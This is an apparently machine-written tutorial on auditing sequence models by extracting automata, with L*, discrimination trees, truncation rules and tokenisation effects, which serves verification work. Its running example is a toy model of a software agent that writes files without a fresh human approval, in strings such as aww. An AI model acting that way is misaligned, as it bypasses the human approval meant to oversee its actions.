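# Auditing a trained sequence model by extracting an automaton and comparing it with a guiding automaton

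## What the audit compares

A sequence model is a program, usually a neural network, that takes in a string of symbols and either classifies the whole string or predicts the next symbol. It learns from examples, so nobody has a list of the strings that a trained model will accept or produce. An automaton audit produces a compact approximation of that list. The auditor builds a small state machine that imitates the model, compares it with a second state machine that defines which strings are permitted, and then tests the model on strings that the two machines treat differently. The method suits cases where the rule for a correct string is exact, such as the order of steps in a protocol or the nesting of brackets in a file format. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, motivate this kind of work with credit scoring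 and medical diagnosis, where a model may have to pass validation before use.

### Strings, languages and automata

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols. A string is a finite sequence of symbols from the alphabet, including the empty string, which has no symbols. In formal language theory, a language is a set of strings. The set is often infinite, and its strings need not mean anything.

All the sections that follow use one small example. Its alphabet has two symbols, a for an approval and w for a write. The strings could describe a software agent that may change a file only when a person has approved the change. The rule requires a new approval before each write, so a string breaks the rule exactly when it starts with w or contains ww. The strings aw and awaw are permitted, while w and aww are not. Approvals do not accumulate, so aaww breaks the rule even though it has two approvals and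 two writes. Any string with no writes, including the empty string, is permitted.

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a machine for deciding whether a string belongs to a language. It consists of an alphabet Σ, a finite set of states Q, a start state q₀, a set F of accepting states, and a transition function δ that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. The machine begins in q₀, follows one transition for each symbol it reads, and accepts the string if it ends in a state in F. A language is regular if some DFA accepts all of its strings and no others.

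The approval rule needs three states. This DFA is the guiding automaton, or guide, of the example:

| State | What has happened so far | Accepting? | Next state on a | Next state on w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | no unused approval | yes | 1 | D |
| 1 | an unused approval | yes | 1 | 0 |
| D | the rule is broken | no | D | D |

On the string aww, the machine goes from 0 to 1, back to 0, and then to D, so it rejects. D is a dead state, meaning that it does not accept and every symbol leads from it back to itself. A string that reaches a dead state can therefore never be extended to an accepted one, so the rule permits a symbol next exactly when its transition avoids the dead state. Diagrams in the literature often leave dead states out. *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2022) does this,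 so counting the circles in such a diagram gives one state too few.

Many different DFAs accept the same language, because one can always split a state into two copies that behave alike. The minimal DFA is the one with the fewest states, and apart from the names of its states it is unique. A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 explains where its states come from. Take a language L and two strings x and y, and treat them as equivalent if no continuation tells them apart:

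x ~ y if and only if, for every string s, xs is in L exactly when ys is in L.

This relation sorts all strings into classes. By the theorem, L is regular if and only if the number of classes is finite, and the minimal DFA has one state for each class. Each state is therefore a class of prefixes with the same permitted continuations. Under the approval rule, the empty string and aw are in the same class because the same strings may follow both. The string a is in a different class because adding w to it gives a permitted string, while adding w to the empty string does not. Strings that have already broken the rule have no permitted continuations, so they are all in one class, and a minimal DFA never has more than one dead state.

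The number of classes, and so the number of states in the minimal DFA, can grow quickly. *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade, 2026) uses languages of balanced brackets with n types of bracket and nesting at most k deep. What may come next depends on which brackets are still open and in what order, so the minimal DFA has one state for each possible sequence of open brackets, plus a dead state, for a total of (1 + n + n² + … + nᵏ) + 1. That makes 8 states with two types and depth two, and 86 with four types and depth three. Without a limit on depth there are infinitely many classes, so a DFA can only approximate the language. A DFA may also be unable to represent what a trained network has learned, because, as Weiss and colleagues point out, some recurrent architectures can count.

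### How a model defines a set of strings

The language of a model that classifies strings is the set of strings it accepts. Weiss and colleagues work mostly with recurrent networks of this kind. A recurrent network keeps a vector of numbers as its state, combines it with each incoming symbol to get the next vector, and passes the last vector to a classifier that accepts or rejects the string. It therefore resembles an automaton, except that its states are points in a continuous space and there may be infinitely many of them. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has no such running state. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) stress in *Automata Extraction from Transformers* that it processes the symbols of its input together. But a transformer trained as a classifier still gives an answer for every string, so its language is just as well defined.

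A language model does something else. Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, define it as a function that assigns to every prefix a probability distribution over the next symbol, where the possible outcomes include a special one for stopping. To generate a string, one draws a symbol from the distribution, appends it, and repeats until the draw comes out as stop. The model in the running example has these probabilities:

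| Prefix so far | a | w | stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| any string that begins with a | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

It generates exactly aw with probability 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.021. The table has only two rows because, in this model, one approval lasts forever. After the first a, a write has probability 0.1 whether or not the last approval was already used for an earlier write.

To get from probabilities to a set of strings, the auditor has to decide which next symbols count as possible. Real networks usually give every symbol at least some tiny probability, so the auditor applies a truncation rule, which discards the unlikely ones. In the example it is enough to count every symbol with a probability above zero. The induced language of the model, meaning the set of strings it can generate under that rule, then contains the empty string and every string that begins with a.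 Its minimal DFA also has three states:

| State | What has happened so far | Accepting? | Next state on a | Next state on w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | no approval yet | yes | 1 | D |
| 1 | at least one approval | yes | 1 | 1 |
| D | a write came first | no | D | D |

This automaton differs from the guide in one transition. After reading w in state 1, the guide returns to state 0, where another write is forbidden, while the model's automaton stays in state 1. In Myhill and Nerode's terms, aw is equivalent to the empty string in the guide and to a in the model's automaton. The difference affects infinitely many strings, namely every string that begins with a and contains ww, the shortest being aww.

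All these errors are over-permissive, meaning that the model allows strings that the guide forbids. Over-restrictive errors, where the model excludes strings that the guide allows, do not occur here, because every string the guide allows is either empty or begins with a, and the model can generate all of those. The two tables also don't show how often the model generates forbidden strings. A probabilistic DFA, which attaches a distribution over next symbols to each state, would record that. Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, extend Myhill and Nerode's classes to language models in order to learn such machines.

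### Three objects, three comparisons

In the example, we can read the model's automaton from its table of probabilities. A trained network has no such table, so the auditor has to build an automaton from the network's outputs and internal numbers. An audit therefore involves the model, the extracted automaton that imitates it, and the guide.

The auditor writes the guiding automaton. The term comes from Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues' study of constrained language models, where the automaton runs in step with the model and masks its output. In each state, it gives weight 1 to the symbols that the model may emit and blocks the others. An audit can instead let the model run without the mask and compare it with the same automaton. An auditor should be clear about which system is being audited, because a masked model cannot emit what the mask blocks. An audit of the masked system will therefore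 find no over-permissive errors, even if the model would make them without the mask.

Fidelity is how well the extracted automaton agrees with the model. Conformance is how well either the model or the extracted automaton agrees with the guide. The auditor wants to know the model's conformance, but testing can only sample it, because the model has no finite description that an algorithm could search for forbidden strings. The extracted automaton and the guide are both finite, so an algorithm can compare them completely and return a string on which they differ whenever one exists. The audit therefore compares the extracted automaton, rather than the model, with the guide, and how well the result applies to the model depends on the extracted automaton's fidelity.

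Suppose the guiding automaton rejects a string that the extracted automaton accepts. If the model also accepts the string, the comparison has found a real error. If the model rejects it, the extraction is wrong and the alarm is false. Running the string on the model shows which is the case. Missed errors are worse. They occur when the model accepts a string that both automata reject, so the comparison shows no disagreement. Checking disagreements therefore removes false alarms but doesn't reveal missed errors, which only a more faithful extraction can reduce.

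In terms of rates, let d stand for the share of strings on which two of the objects disagree, with all three measured on the same distribution of strings. Then

d(model, guide) ≤ d(model, extracted automaton) + d(extracted automaton, guide).

If the extracted automaton matches the guide perfectly, the last term is zero, but the model may still break the rule as often as the extracted automaton fails to imitate the model.

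In the running example, an extracted automaton can have high fidelity and perfect conformance and still miss the model's only fault. Suppose the extraction wrongly returns an exact copy of the guide. This copy disagrees with the model on every string that contains ww. Let x be the probability that a ww is still to come when the last symbol was a, and let y be the same probability when the last symbol was w. Then x = 0.6x + 0.1y and y = 0.6x + 0.1, which gives x = 1/34. The model starts with an a with probability 0.7, so the copy disagrees with it on 0.7/34, or about 2.1 percent, of the strings that the model generates. The copy would therefore have about 98 percent fidelity and 100 percent conformance.

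An extracted automaton can have high fidelity to a model that has not learned the target language. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, a transformer built for classifying text, on sixteen regular languages. They reported separately how often the transformer agreed with the language and how often the extracted automaton agreed with the transformer, using sets of strings of which about half belonged to the language. For Parity, where membership depends on whether the count of a symbol is odd or even, the transformer agreed with the language on 50.13 percent of strings, no better than guessing. The extracted automaton agreed with the transformer on 99.63 percent. The second figure shows that the extraction worked, but it is no evidence that the transformer learned Parity.

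Even as a measure of the extraction, the 99.63 percent fidelity on Parity calls for some care, because it may have been easy to reach. A transformer that gave the same answer to nearly every string would be right about half the time on a balanced set, and an automaton with one state could imitate it. The figure is also hard to reconcile with another result. The method extracts its automaton from a recurrent network trained to mimic the transformer, and on Parity that network matched the transformer on only 49.94 percent of strings. On binary numbers divisible by three, the transformer agreed with the language on only 47.83 percent of strings, and the automaton agreed with the transformer on only 69.11 percent. An auditor could conclude from the first of these rates that the model had failed, but the automaton would be weak evidence about how.

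A network can reach perfect test accuracy without learning the target language exactly. Weiss and colleagues trained recurrent networks to 100 percent accuracy on both training and test sets for simple languages, but extraction still found strings that some of these networks misclassified.

### A short history

Automaton extraction is nearly as old as the recurrent networks it was first used on. Cleeremans and colleagues showed in 1989 that a simple recurrent network that learns a regular language groups its internal states much as an automaton for that language would. Watrous and Kuhn (1991), in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, and Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, then extracted automata from trained networks. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction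 of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied the quality of the extracted rules. They divided the space of network states into equal cells and made each cell that the network reached a state of the automaton. This was workable for networks with eight hidden values but impractical for networks with hundreds. In 2018 Weiss and colleagues introduced extraction by queries, in which a learning algorithm queries the network and refines its automaton whenever an answer contradicts it. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues extracted DFAs from transformer classifiers, and Carrasco and colleagues learned probabilistic automata from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, while a guide constrained its output. Bhattamishra and colleagues have since extracted DFAs from small transformer language models, compared them with the intended DFAs, and obtained strings on which the two differ. They put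 the practical limit of their algorithm at a few thousand states and warn that the strings a large language model can generate may not form a regular language.

### The steps of the audit

1. Choose the alphabet, fix the rule that decides which strings count as the model's, and write the guide.
2. Extract a finite automaton, either by querying the model or from its internal states.
3. Test the extracted automaton against the model on fresh strings, and refine it where they disagree.
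4. Compare the extracted automaton with the guide and collect witness strings, on which the two disagree.
5. Run every witness string on the model, and keep as errors only those that the model confirms.
6. For a language model, work out how probable the confirmed errors are.

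## Choosing the alphabet, the model's language and the guide

Before extracting an automaton, the auditor decides what the symbols stand for, which strings count as belonging to the model's language, and which strings the guide permits. Changing any of these decisions can change the audit's findings, even if the model stays the same.

### Turning outputs into a yes or no

A classifier usually computes a score and accepts a string when the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold shrinks the set of accepted strings, so an audit of a deployed classifier should use the deployed threshold. A language model computes probabilities for the next symbol and doesn't accept or reject whole strings. Yang, Svete and colleagues (2025) prove in *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* that, for some idealised kinds of transformer, a model that generates symbol by symbol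 can define languages that no classifier of the same kind can. A theorem about which languages transformers recognise may therefore not hold when they are used to generate strings.

Accepting every string whose total probability exceeds some cutoff always produces a finite language, because the probabilities of all strings add up to at most 1. With a cutoff of 0.001, for example, the language has at most 1,000 strings. Long strings fall below the cutoff even when every step is likely. In the running example, a string of twenty approvals has probability 0.7 × 0.6¹⁹ × 0.3, or about 0.000013.

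Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, apply the cutoff at each step instead. A string belongs to the model's language if every symbol in it, and the stop at its end, has a probability of at least ε given the symbols before it. They also point out that one model has many languages, because ε can vary. With a small enough ε, the language of a standard network contains every possible string.

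Text-generation software already uses rules of this kind to avoid unlikely symbols. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, describe the common ones in a uniform way, as different tests for which symbols stay active after a given prefix:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable symbols.
- Top-p sorts the symbols by probability and keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed it because a small k cuts off reasonable options when many symbols are plausible, while a large k lets in bad ones when only a few are.
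- Min-p keeps every symbol whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most probable symbol's. Minh, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, designed it to be strict when the model is confident and lenient when it is not.
- ε-sampling keeps every symbol whose probability exceeds a fixed ε.

Bhattamishra and colleagues turn any such rule into a language. Let T be the rule, and let C(y) be the set of symbols, possibly including stop, that T keeps after the prefix y. The truncated support of the model is

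L = { w₁…w_N : wₙ₊₁ is in C(w₁…wₙ) for every n from 0 to N − 1, and stop is in C(w₁…w_N) }.

The auditor can check whether a string belongs to L without sampling. For aww, the auditor looks up whether the rule keeps a at the start, w after a, w after aw, and stop after aww. If the rule drops any of these, aww is not in L.

In the running example, the probabilities after the first approval are 0.6 for a, 0.3 for stop and 0.1 for w, and the result depends on whether w survives:

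| Rule | Kept after the first a | What the model can generate | Errors an audit can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| top-k, k = 2 | a, stop | only strings of a's | missing strings, such as aw |
| top-p, p = 0.9 | a, stop | only strings of a's | missing strings, such as aw |
| top-p, p = 0.95 | a, stop, w | the empty string and every string that begins with a | forbidden strings, such as aww |
| min-p, fraction 0.2 | a, stop | only strings of a's | missing strings, such as aw |
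| min-p, fraction 0.05 | a, stop, w | the empty string and every string that begins with a | forbidden strings, such as aww |

At p = 0.9, a and stop together reach the threshold exactly, so the rule drops w. The model then appears too cautious, since it never writes even with an approval. At p = 0.95 the rule keeps w, and the model appears too permissive. (The tie at 0.9 is a trap of its own. In double-precision arithmetic, 0.6 + 0.3 comes out slightly below 0.9, and a program that compares the two numbers directly will keep w.)

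Bhattamishra and colleagues found a similar jump in a real model. They prompted the one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Byte Latent Transformer, a language model that works on bytes, to generate strings of the form (10)*, meaning "10" repeated any number of times. With p = 0.9, the automaton they extracted differed from the intended one on only two strings. With p = 0.95, the extracted automaton produced more than 500 erroneous strings. The seven-billion-parameter version was less sensitive to p. An auditor who reported only the p = 0.9 result for the smaller model would have made it look nearly perfect.

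Raising p can add symbols but never remove them, so any forbidden string the model can generate at 0.9 can also be generated at 0.95. It makes sense to audit at the deployed setting, because that determines what users can receive, and then at a looser one to see which errors the deployed setting narrowly excludes. Li and colleagues note that models trained further after their initial training on text prediction are often overconfident, so only a few symbols survive truncation at each step. Strict truncation could therefore hide many errors in such models.

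Very loose settings also have a drawback, because a network's small probabilities are partly noise. Suppose the model's log probability for a symbol is never more than δ below the symbol's log probability in the process that produced the training text. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) shows that any fixed cutoff of at least 1 − e^(−δ) then removes every symbol that cannot occur in that process. But it may also remove legitimate symbols. With δ = 0.2 the cutoff is about 0.18, which would remove w after an approval, where the approval rule allows it. Because truncation can cause strings to go missing, an auditor who finds missing strings should check whether they reappear under a looser rule before attributing their absence to training.

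Temperature also affects which symbols some truncation rules keep. Software usually divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before computing probabilities, so a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. At temperature 2, the example's probabilities after an approval become roughly 0.47 for a, 0.33 for stop and 0.19 for w, and top-p at 0.9 now keeps w. Temperature doesn't affect top-k because it doesn't change the order of the symbols. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) proposes another rule that temperature doesn't affect, which looks for a sharp drop in the sorted raw scores relative to their range. For top-p and min-p, the temperature is effectively part of the truncation rule, and the auditor should record it as such.

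Finally, a truncation rule can remove the option to stop. With k = 1, the example model always continues with another a, so its truncated support is empty. Carrasco and colleagues give a less obvious example, a small probabilistic automaton that begins 70 percent of its strings with b. Keeping only the two most probable symbols removes stop from the state reached after b. The rule still allows b as a first symbol, but no finite string begins with it, and the remaining finite strings have a total probability of only 0.3. To rule out such cases, Bhattamishra and colleagues assume that generation under the rule ends with probability 1.

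### Characters, tokens or events

Most language models read and write tokens, which are chunks of text such as words or parts of words. Tokens are the easiest alphabet to query because the model already assigns probabilities to them, but several token sequences can spell the same text. *Validating Large Language Models with ReLM* (Kuchnik, Smith and Amvrosiadis, 2022) gives the example of "The", which GPT-2's vocabulary can encode in four ways: as one token, as T followed by he, as Th followed by e, or letter by letter. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, always produces the same one of these, called the canonical encoding, but the model can generate any of them. In the paper's samples, about 3 percent of GPT-2's unprompted outputs and 2 percent of those of the larger GPT-2 XL were not canonical. Those rates are for 2019 models, but the ambiguity comes from the token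 vocabulary and isn't peculiar to GPT-2.

An auditor who asks whether a model can generate a certain text therefore also needs a rule for which tokenisations count. The auditor can say yes if any tokenisation of the text survives truncation. This covers everything a user might see, but a text of n characters can have up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ tokenisations. Checking only the canonical tokenisation takes little compute, but it misses text that the model can produce only through another tokenisation. Bhattamishra and colleagues warn that an automaton over tokens describes token sequences, and that one cannot in general read it as an automaton over characters.

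Byte-level models avoid the problem of choosing which tokenisation to check, because a given text has only one sequence of bytes. Their alphabet is also much smaller, with at most 256 byte values plus stop instead of tens of thousands of tokens. Extraction takes more computation as the alphabet grows. This is why Bhattamishra and colleagues chose byte-level models for their experiments with large language models.

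Alternatively, the symbols can stand for whole phrases or events, like approvals and writes in the running example. Carrasco and colleagues did this with GPT-2. They first assign a piece of text to each symbol σ, and the tokenizer then splits the text into tokens t₁, …, tₘ. The probability of the symbol after a prefix u is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(σ | u) = P(t₁ | u) × P(t₂ | u t₁) × … × P(tₘ | u t₁ … tₘ₋₁).

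The result can depend heavily on how the tokenizer splits the text. Carrasco and colleagues compared which of ten fields GPT-2 favours after "The man was trained in" and after "The woman was trained in". With one tokenizer setting, "medicine" was a single token that included the space before it. With another it became three tokens, "med", "ic" and "ine", without the space. They kept the two most probable fields in each case:

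| Sentence about | With the space | Without the space |
|---|---|---|
| a man | medicine 0.57, engineering 0.43 | art 0.72, math 0.28 |
| a woman | medicine 0.65, business 0.35 | art 0.80, engineering 0.20 |

Someone studying gender bias would reach different conclusions from the two columns, because engineering appears only for the man when the space is included and only for the woman when it is left out. Ordinary English has a space before the word, so leaving it out gives the model an odd text to continue. The formula is also limited because it covers only one tokenisation of the text and includes cases where the text is the start of a longer word, as when "art" continues to "article".

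The mapping gets harder with broader events. A write in the running example could be any of thousands of commands that change a file. If the auditor picks one command to stand for w, the audit tests only that command, and the model may treat others differently. To map text back to symbols, a person or a program has to label each action in an agent's log, and wrong labels look like model errors.

The alphabet also limits which rules the guide can encode. With a single symbol for all writes, no guide can require that an approval be for the same file as the write that follows. Encoding this rule for n files takes an approval symbol and a write symbol for each file, and the guide must track which files have an unused approval. That takes 2ⁿ states plus a dead state, so ten files require 1,025 states. If the rule treats each file independently, it is often better to audit one file at a time and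 leave actions on the other files out of the string.

For a prompted model, the empty string corresponds to the end of the prompt, so a different prompt gives a different language. Bhattamishra and colleagues' prompts contained an instruction, a description of the language and several example strings. They also restricted the model's vocabulary to the symbols of the language and a newline, which served as the stop symbol. Without this restriction, the model might start its answer with an explanation, which would not be a string over the alphabet. Their results describe the model together with that prompt and that restriction.

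When the vocabulary is restricted, applying a rule such as top-p before or after the restriction can change which symbols are kept. Suppose the full model gives probability 0.6 to one symbol outside the alphabet and divides the remaining 0.4 among a, stop and w in the example's proportions, so that they get 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04. Top-p at 0.95 on the full vocabulary drops w, because the other three add up to 0.96. If the software first removes the outside symbol and rescales the rest, w rises to 0.1 and the same rule keeps it.

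### Writing and checking the guide

The auditor can write the guide as a regular expression, which is a compact pattern for strings. The approval rule requires an a directly before every w, so its pattern is (a|aw)*, meaning any number of blocks that are each either a or aw. Standard algorithms convert such a pattern into an automaton. If the rule comes from a protocol, the auditor can instead copy the protocol's diagram, with its stages as states and its allowed actions as transitions.

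A third possibility is temporal logic, which describes how events may follow each other. Yang and colleagues use a version with operators that look back through the string. In it, Y means "at the previous position" and H means "at all earlier positions". The approval rule then becomes

(w → Y a) ∧ H(w → Y a).

The first part means that if the last symbol is w, the symbol before it is a. The second part applies the same condition to every earlier position.

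Temporal logic often describes systems that run forever, but the strings in an audit are finite, so the auditor should check what a formula requires at the end of a string. For example, a stricter rule might also require a write to use up every approval before the string ends. The string a would break this rule, but aw would satisfy it. After a, the guide should therefore be in a state that is neither accepting nor dead. An auditor who treats this state as dead will write a guide that forbids aw.

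Some simple automata have no equivalent formula in this logic. Yang and colleagues show that this logic corresponds to counter-free automata. Each of these has a number k such that, from any state, reading any string k times in a row leads to the same state as reading it k + 1 times. The guide for the approval rule is counter-free with k = 2. An automaton that checks whether the number of approvals is even is not counter-free, because each a switches it between its two states. For such a rule, the auditor has to write the automaton directly or use a regular expression.

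The guide needs a transition for every state and symbol. Protocol diagrams usually show only allowed actions, so the auditor adds a dead state and sends all missing transitions there. The auditor then minimises the automaton. Suppose the auditor has drawn separate states for "nothing has happened yet" and "the last action was a write". The standard procedure starts with two groups, the accepting and the non-accepting states, and splits a group whenever some symbol takes its members to different groups. The symbol w leads to the dead state from both of the auditor's separate states but not from state 1, so state 1 splits off. No symbol separates the other two, so they merge into state 0. If states the auditor thought were different merge, either the distinction was irrelevant or the guide is missing part of the rule.

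Minimising cannot detect a guide that encodes the wrong rule, so the auditor also needs to test the guide on strings that people have classified without using it. The string aawwaw uses all six transitions of the example guide. The guide should accept its prefixes up to aaw and reject every longer one. The prefix aaww is particularly useful because a guide that lets approvals accumulate would wrongly accept it. If that guide rejected the full string later for another reason, checking only the full string would miss the mistake. Any mistake in the guide that these checks miss will later lead the auditor to report real model behaviour as an error when nobody objects to it.

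### What the guide cannot say

A finite automaton cannot count without limit. Suppose approvals did accumulate, so that the number of writes could never exceed the number of approvals so far. After n approvals, the rule would allow up to n writes in a row, so each n would need its own state. The rule becomes regular if the auditor caps the number of unused approvals. A cap of three requires four states, for zero to three unused approvals, plus a dead state.

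A limit on depth also makes the language of nested brackets regular, and Hewitt and colleagues justify the limit for human language with evidence that clauses nested in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep. But the automaton for a regular language can still have too many states to write out and audit, even when a network can easily learn the language. With 100,000 types of bracket and a depth limit of three, they calculate that the automaton has about 10²⁰ states, while they show that a recurrent network needs only 150 hidden units to generate the same language.

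A depth limit also changes the rule, because a guide that allows four levels will reject a balanced string with five. The auditor then has to decide whether a deeper string is an error or outside the audit. This comes up in practice because some software enforces rules that no finite automaton can express. Dang and Ermon (2026), *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, note that the tool Outlines uses regular expressions and automata, while the newer XGrammar and Guidance use context-free grammars, which can describe unlimited nesting.

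### Reference or mask

These tools use the rule as a mask. If the mask is the guide from the running example, the model cannot generate aww at any setting of p, whatever it has learned. The absence of forbidden strings in the output is therefore no evidence about the model. If the auditor finds a forbidden string, the mask or its implementation is faulty.

A model can perform very differently with and without such a constraint. Dang and Ermon tested Dream-7B, which fills in several positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right, on a benchmark of function calls. With random sampling, it got 22.3 percent right without the constraint and 69.0 percent with it. For such models, blocking symbols one position at a time isn't enough. If "1." and ".1" are both valid numbers, a model that fills both positions at once can combine them into "..", so Dang and Ermon apply the automaton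 to the whole string. The definition of truncated support would need a similar change, because it assumes that every symbol follows a prefix.

An audit of a masked system can still find missing strings. In the running example with p = 0.9, the mask permits w after an approval, but truncation removes it, so the system never writes. The order of masking and truncation matters here too, because software that truncates first may keep only forbidden symbols, and masking then removes them all. Carrasco and colleagues mask first and then keep the most probable of the remaining symbols. Masking also changes the probabilities of the permitted strings, even where the set of those strings stays the same.

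To learn whether the model follows the rule by itself, the auditor has to switch the mask off and use the guide only as a reference. A mask built from a different automaton can still help find forbidden strings. The ReLM software of Kuchnik and colleagues lets a user describe the strings of interest with a regular expression, then steers the model through the corresponding automaton. According to *Replicating ReLM Results* (2025), ReLM can do this by random sampling or by a shortest-path search that returns the most probable matches first. If the expression describes the forbidden strings, every match breaks the rule, and the model's unmasked probabilities show how likely it is to produce each match without steering.

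## Extracting an automaton by querying the model

Once the auditor has the alphabet, the truncation rule and the guide, they can build the extracted automaton. One method that needs no access to the model's internals uses an algorithm that picks strings, finds out whether each belongs to the model's language, and builds a DFA from the answers.

The standard algorithm is L⋆, which Dana Angluin introduced in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987). It uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a given string belongs to the language, which for a language model means checking every step of the string against the truncation rule. An equivalence query checks whether a complete DFA matches the language, and returns either yes or a counterexample, which is a string on which the two differ. Nobody can answer an equivalence query about a neural network with certainty,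 so in practice testing replaces it. L⋆ is easiest to understand if we first assume that all answers are correct.

### The table in L⋆

L⋆ keeps a list of access strings, each of which represents a state and leads to it from the start, and a list of distinguishing suffixes, which it appends to strings to tell them apart. Together they define a table in which the row of a string u records, for each suffix t, whether the model's language contains ut. If two strings have different rows, some suffix separates them, so they lead to different states by the Myhill–Nerode theorem. L⋆ treats strings with the same row as equivalent until it finds a suffix that separates them.

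1. Start with the empty string as the only access string and the only suffix.
2. Close the table. For each access string u and symbol σ, fill in the row of uσ. If no access string has the same row, make uσ an access string as well, and repeat.
3. Build a hypothesis with one state per access string. A state accepts if the model accepts its access string, and σ leads from u to the access string whose row equals the row of uσ.
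4. Make an equivalence query. If it returns a counterexample, use it to find a new access string and a new suffix, and go back to step 2.

The model from the running example, with a truncation rule that keeps w after an approval, accepts the empty string and a, so these have the same row. It rejects w, so w becomes an access string. It also rejects wa and ww, so their rows match w's and the table is closed. The hypothesis has two states. The start state accepts and loops on a, while w leads to a dead state, so the hypothesis accepts only strings of a's.

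The model can also generate aw, so aw is a counterexample. To find the error in the hypothesis, L⋆ replaces part of the counterexample with an access string and queries the model on the result. After reading a, the hypothesis is back in its start state, whose access string is empty. If a and the empty string were equivalent, removing a from aw would not change the answer. But the model accepts aw and rejects w, so L⋆ adds a as a new access string and w as a new suffix.

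This works for counterexamples of any length. The model and the hypothesis disagree on the original counterexample. They agree once L⋆ has replaced the whole string with an access string, because they agree on all access strings. The model's output must therefore change somewhere in between. A binary search finds such a place with about ten queries for a counterexample of 1,000 symbols.

The table now looks like this:

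| String | Accepted as it is? | Accepted with w appended? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | yes | no | access string |
| a | yes | yes | access string |
| w | no | no | access string |
| aa | yes | yes | same state as a |
| aw | yes | yes | same state as a |
| wa | no | no | same state as w |
| ww | no | no | same state as w |

To fill in the row of aw, L⋆ has to query aww, on which the model and the guide differ. The model accepts aww, so aw leads to the same state as a. If the model followed the guide, it would reject aww, and aw would lead back to the start. The auditor didn't have to suspect aww in advance, because closing the table required that query. The new hypothesis is the model's three-state automaton, and no counterexample to it exists. The whole run queried 11 different strings.

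Angluin's original version instead makes every prefix of the counterexample an access string, then looks for two access strings with the same row whose successors under some symbol have different rows. In the example it finds the same suffix, w, but needs 14 strings because aw is now an access string too.

L⋆ never finds more states than the model's minimal DFA has, because for each pair of access strings the table has a suffix that separates them. If the minimal DFA has n states, L⋆ therefore needs at most n − 1 counterexamples. If the extracted automaton has more states than the minimal guide, the table already contains a string that the model gets wrong. Two of the access strings must lead to the same state of the guide, while some suffix t in the table separates them in the model. With t appended, the guide classifies both strings the same way and the model doesn't, so the model is wrong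 on exactly one of them. The automata can also differ when they have the same number of states, as in the running example, where both have three.

### Discrimination trees

Some cells in the table are unnecessary. The model rejects wa, and w is the only access string it rejects, so wa can only match w and the query waw is not needed. The KV algorithm, which Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani described in a 1994 textbook, avoids such queries by storing the suffixes in a discrimination tree. Each inner node holds a suffix, and each leaf holds an access string. To place a new string, the algorithm starts at the root. At each inner node, it appends the node's suffix to the string, queries the result, and follows the yes or no branch until it reaches a leaf.

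The tree for the running example has the empty suffix at its root. Strings that the model rejects go to the leaf for w. Strings that it accepts go to a second node, which tests them with the suffix w appended. If the model rejects the longer string, the original goes to the leaf for the empty string; if it accepts, the original goes to the leaf for a. Placing aw therefore takes two queries, aw and aww, while placing wa takes only the query wa. Finding every transition of the final automaton this way requires querying 9 strings instead of 11.

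The savings grow with the number of states. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026) note in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query* that a tree for n states needs at most n − 1 suffixes, and each new string follows only one path through it. For 86 states, a balanced tree needs about 7 queries per string, while a table with 85 suffixes has 85 cells per row. In the worst case, when the tree is completely lopsided, some strings also need 85 queries.

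The extra queries in the table can, however, uncover a state before anyone finds a counterexample. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig won an extraction competition using both algorithms (*Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, 2023). They found that L⋆ finishes in fewer rounds and depends less on the quality of the tests. KV needs n rounds for n states, but this makes it easy to stop early when an automaton keeps growing.

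### Using the model's next-symbol labels

A membership query returns only yes or no. A language model with a truncation rule provides more information, because after every prefix the rule determines which symbols may follow and whether the string may end. Bhattamishra and colleagues extended L⋆ to use these next-symbol labels and call the result L⋆nsp, for "next symbol prediction".

In the running example, the string a refutes the first hypothesis, even though both the model and the hypothesis accept it, because the model's labels permit w after a and the hypothesis forbids it. Every non-empty string that the model generates begins with a, so 70 percent of its strings reveal the mistake. Without the labels, only the 17.5 percent that contain a w would reveal it. The labels also help refute the mistaken extraction described earlier, the exact copy of the guide. Without them, only the 2.1 percent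 of strings that contain ww would contradict it, but with them every string that contains a w does, which raises the share to 17.5 percent.

The labels make it possible to learn from accepted strings alone. This is useful because a language model generates strings in its language but is not a natural source of strings outside it. Without the labels, accepted strings aren't enough. For example, if the model's language consists only of strings of a's and the hypothesis accepts everything, both accept every string of a's and all its prefixes. No string the model accepts reveals the difference, but a label that forbids another symbol, w, does reveal it.

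Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If two minimal DFAs differ and the model's language isn't empty, some string in the language has labels on which they disagree. The proof starts from any string z on which the hypothesis is wrong:

- If the model accepts z, then z itself is the string.
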